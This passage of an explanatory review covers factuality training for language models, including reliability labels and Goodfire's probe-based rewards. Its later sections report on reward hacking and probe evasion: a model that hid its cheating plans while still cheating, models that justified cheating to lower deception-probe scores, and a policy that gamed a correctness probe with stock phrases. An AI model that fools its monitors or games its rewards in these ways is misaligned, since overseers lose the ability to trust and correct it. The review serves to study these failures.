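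The confidences also vary in quality. On biographies, calibration error was 0.189 after training, compared with 0.124 for confidences computed from the untrained model's token probabilities, which were also slightly better at ranking true claims above false ones. When Liu and Wang applied CURE to Qwen3-4B, accuracy on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4%, but on biographies only 24.6% of the trained model's claims were supported.

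### Marking reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, replaces the numbers with two labels, "reliable" and "unreliable", and trains the model without a reward. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning, and the step's label depends on the share of claims that are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever rests on unreliable steps. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to label its own steps and answer accordingly. The unreliable steps stay in the reasoning, so the model can still explore ideas that it later leaves out of the answer.

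In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%. In a check by GPT-5, 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. Smaller models also went through distillation, in which a larger model trained the same way corrects their token probabilities on text they wrote.

The table gives the average VeriScore F1, which combines the supported share with recall, over five sets of long-answer questions.

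| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Reliability labels | Labels and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

The labels beat both web-checked rewards on every model, but the rewards performed suspiciously badly on the smaller Qwen models. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' own experiment, Binary RAR roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies with almost no loss of correct claims, which must raise F1. In this comparison, the same F1 rose only from 39.9 to 40.1, so the retrained baselines evidently didn't reproduce the published effect. The 3 to 10 points that labels alone gained over the untrained models are therefore more reliable than their lead over the rewards.

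The labels and the rewritten answers both contribute to the method's gains. On Qwen3-14B, training on the original answers with labels raised the average by 0.5 points, training on rewritten answers without labels raised it by 2.3, and combining the two raised it by 5.6. The labels also affect what the model writes, since switching some of them from "unreliable" to "reliable" made answers longer and the reverse made them shorter.

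Qwen's final answers had 56% to 63% fewer tokens but a higher F1 score. Much of the lost text was therefore probably unsupported or contained no claims. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect its own preferences. While rewriting, it could also have identified claims as false and deleted them regardless of their labels.

### Goodfire's probes as a reward

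CURE still checks claims on the web throughout its last stage. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) instead run the fact checks in advance and train probes to predict the results. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

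Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's long answers and judged attempts to repair the false ones. Four probes learned from these labels, and each has its own place in the pipeline:

1. The first finds the spans of text that contain a factual claim.
2. The second estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
3. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, the policy receives a separate prompt in which it keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. The third probe grades retractions.
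4. The fourth grades corrections, which must name the error and supply a true replacement.

The reward is the grade from the relevant probe multiplied by two scores from the untrained Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so Prasad and colleagues added a constraint to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

Using probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, excluding the fact checks used to label the probes' training data. Running the same number of checks with Gemini and web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's own article, *Features as Rewards*, gives a lower cost of roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps and estimates that the same budget would have paid for three to five steps of web checks.

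### The 58% reduction in parts

Of the published 58% reduction in hallucinations, only 10 percentage points come from the trained policy writing on its own. Another 35 come from inserting repairs into the answer while the policy is still writing it, which stops later claims from building on an error. The remaining 13 come from the repairs themselves. The 58% reduction also depends on sampling 32 repairs for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one.

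Untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same detection probes and inserted repairs, so more than half of the total effect did not require reinforcement learning.

The policy's own error rate fell by 10% with almost no change in the number of claims per answer, which was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after. Gemini had no clear preference between the two models' answers. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was two points, on MMLU. Most of the factuality rewards discussed so far lowered the error rate much more, but they also shortened answers or increased refusals.

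The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained policy's answers, and 15% of the claims they flagged were actually supported. Of the hallucinations they caught, the policy corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, so it adequately repaired about a third of all hallucinations in its answers. Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as a measure of the model's uncertainty, so confident errors may be common among the hallucinations the probes missed. If Gemma represents a false birthplace just as it represents a true one, the probe cannot distinguish them.

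However, activations hold information that the model's own statements lack. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 repairs per hallucination from untrained Gemma. Using a probe to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10.

### Can the policy learn to satisfy the probe?

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post from February 2026, objects that training against a tool for reading a model's internals destroys the tool. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". They often cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat stopped writing them down but kept cheating.

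A policy could fool a hallucination probe by making its activations on a false claim resemble those on a true one, or by wording the false claim so that even an unmodified model would represent it as true.

Goodfire's main precaution is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. During training, they read this copy's activations as it processes the policy's text, so changes to the policy's own activations can't affect the reward, and no gradient passes through the probes. To check whether the probes still worked on the trained model, Prasad and colleagues also ran them on the policy's activations. The rates of successful repair were essentially the same, though they tested this on only one training run.

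Measured by Gemini's web check, successful repairs became more common for most of the training, which would not happen if the policy had only learned misleading phrases that score well on the probe. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, adds in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026) that when training went too far, the model became incoherent before it learned to evade the probe. However, Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probe would reward that claim and the evaluation would count it as correct. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also say that further training might make evading the probe the easier option.

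Later experiments show both outcomes. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study from FAR AI, trained models against deception probes on coding tasks where they could cheat. Some models learned to justify the cheating in ways that lowered the probe's score, but combining a strong KL penalty with a strong probe penalty could produce honest models. The study also found that activations drift during reinforcement learning whether or not a probe is part of the reward. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average score of 0.376 for such probes after training that never used them, where guessing would give 0.5. It argues that the probes may never have measured truth, because the true answer in their training data was always the answer the task called for, and a probe could have learned either.

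In the closest test of a probe for correctness, rewarding the model with the probe's output made it less accurate. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle. Their probe separated right from wrong solutions almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.98. When it became the only reward, its average output rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, starting from a weaker model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

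Right answers in the probe's training data tended to contain phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", so the probe associated those phrases with correctness, and the policy in the second run learned to use them. After training, every answer contained at least three such stock features, compared with 15% of answers from a model trained on correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy read the probe from a copy of the model that they updated during training, so their setup was weaker than Goodfire's. But a probe read from a fixed copy could also have associated those phrases with correctness.

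Multiplying the probe's score by a check of whether the solution was actually correct prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Goodfire also multiplies its probe's score by scores for legibility and relevance, but neither depends on truth, so a clear, relevant and false correction can still earn the full reward if the probe accepts it.

The results probably differ partly because an honest way to earn the reward was easier to learn in some experiments than in others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of this research, points out that a model can easily learn to answer when it has the information and say so when it doesn't. A small model can't easily learn to solve harder arithmetic, so imitating the style of correct solutions is an easier way to score well. If so, probe rewards should be safer for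 retractions than for corrections, since a correction requires the model to produce the right answer. The review also cites an experiment in which the only way to earn the reward was to produce harmful text that evaded the probe. Models learned to evade probes that score single tokens, but not probes that use attention across the text, as Goodfire's do.

Another option is to keep a gold answer in the reward. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained models to answer from retrieved documents with

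R = α·F1 − λ·H

where F1 is the overlap with the gold answer, and H is a risk score between 0 and 1 that a frozen classifier computes from the model's attention activations. This is the general penalty formula with an internal signal as U, and it scores the answer as a whole. The share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 points lower than with the strongest rival system, depending on the model. A policy that only learned to look safe to the classifier would still lose the reward for matching the gold answer. Overlap with a short gold answer says little about the other claims in a long one, though, so those would depend on the classifier alone.

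For open-ended answers, Prasad and colleagues suggest a cascade that uses a web check when the probe is unsure. This would improve the reward on borderline claims, but a policy that has learned to fool the probe produces false claims that the probe accepts with high confidence. Catching those would require web checks on a random sample of accepted claims.
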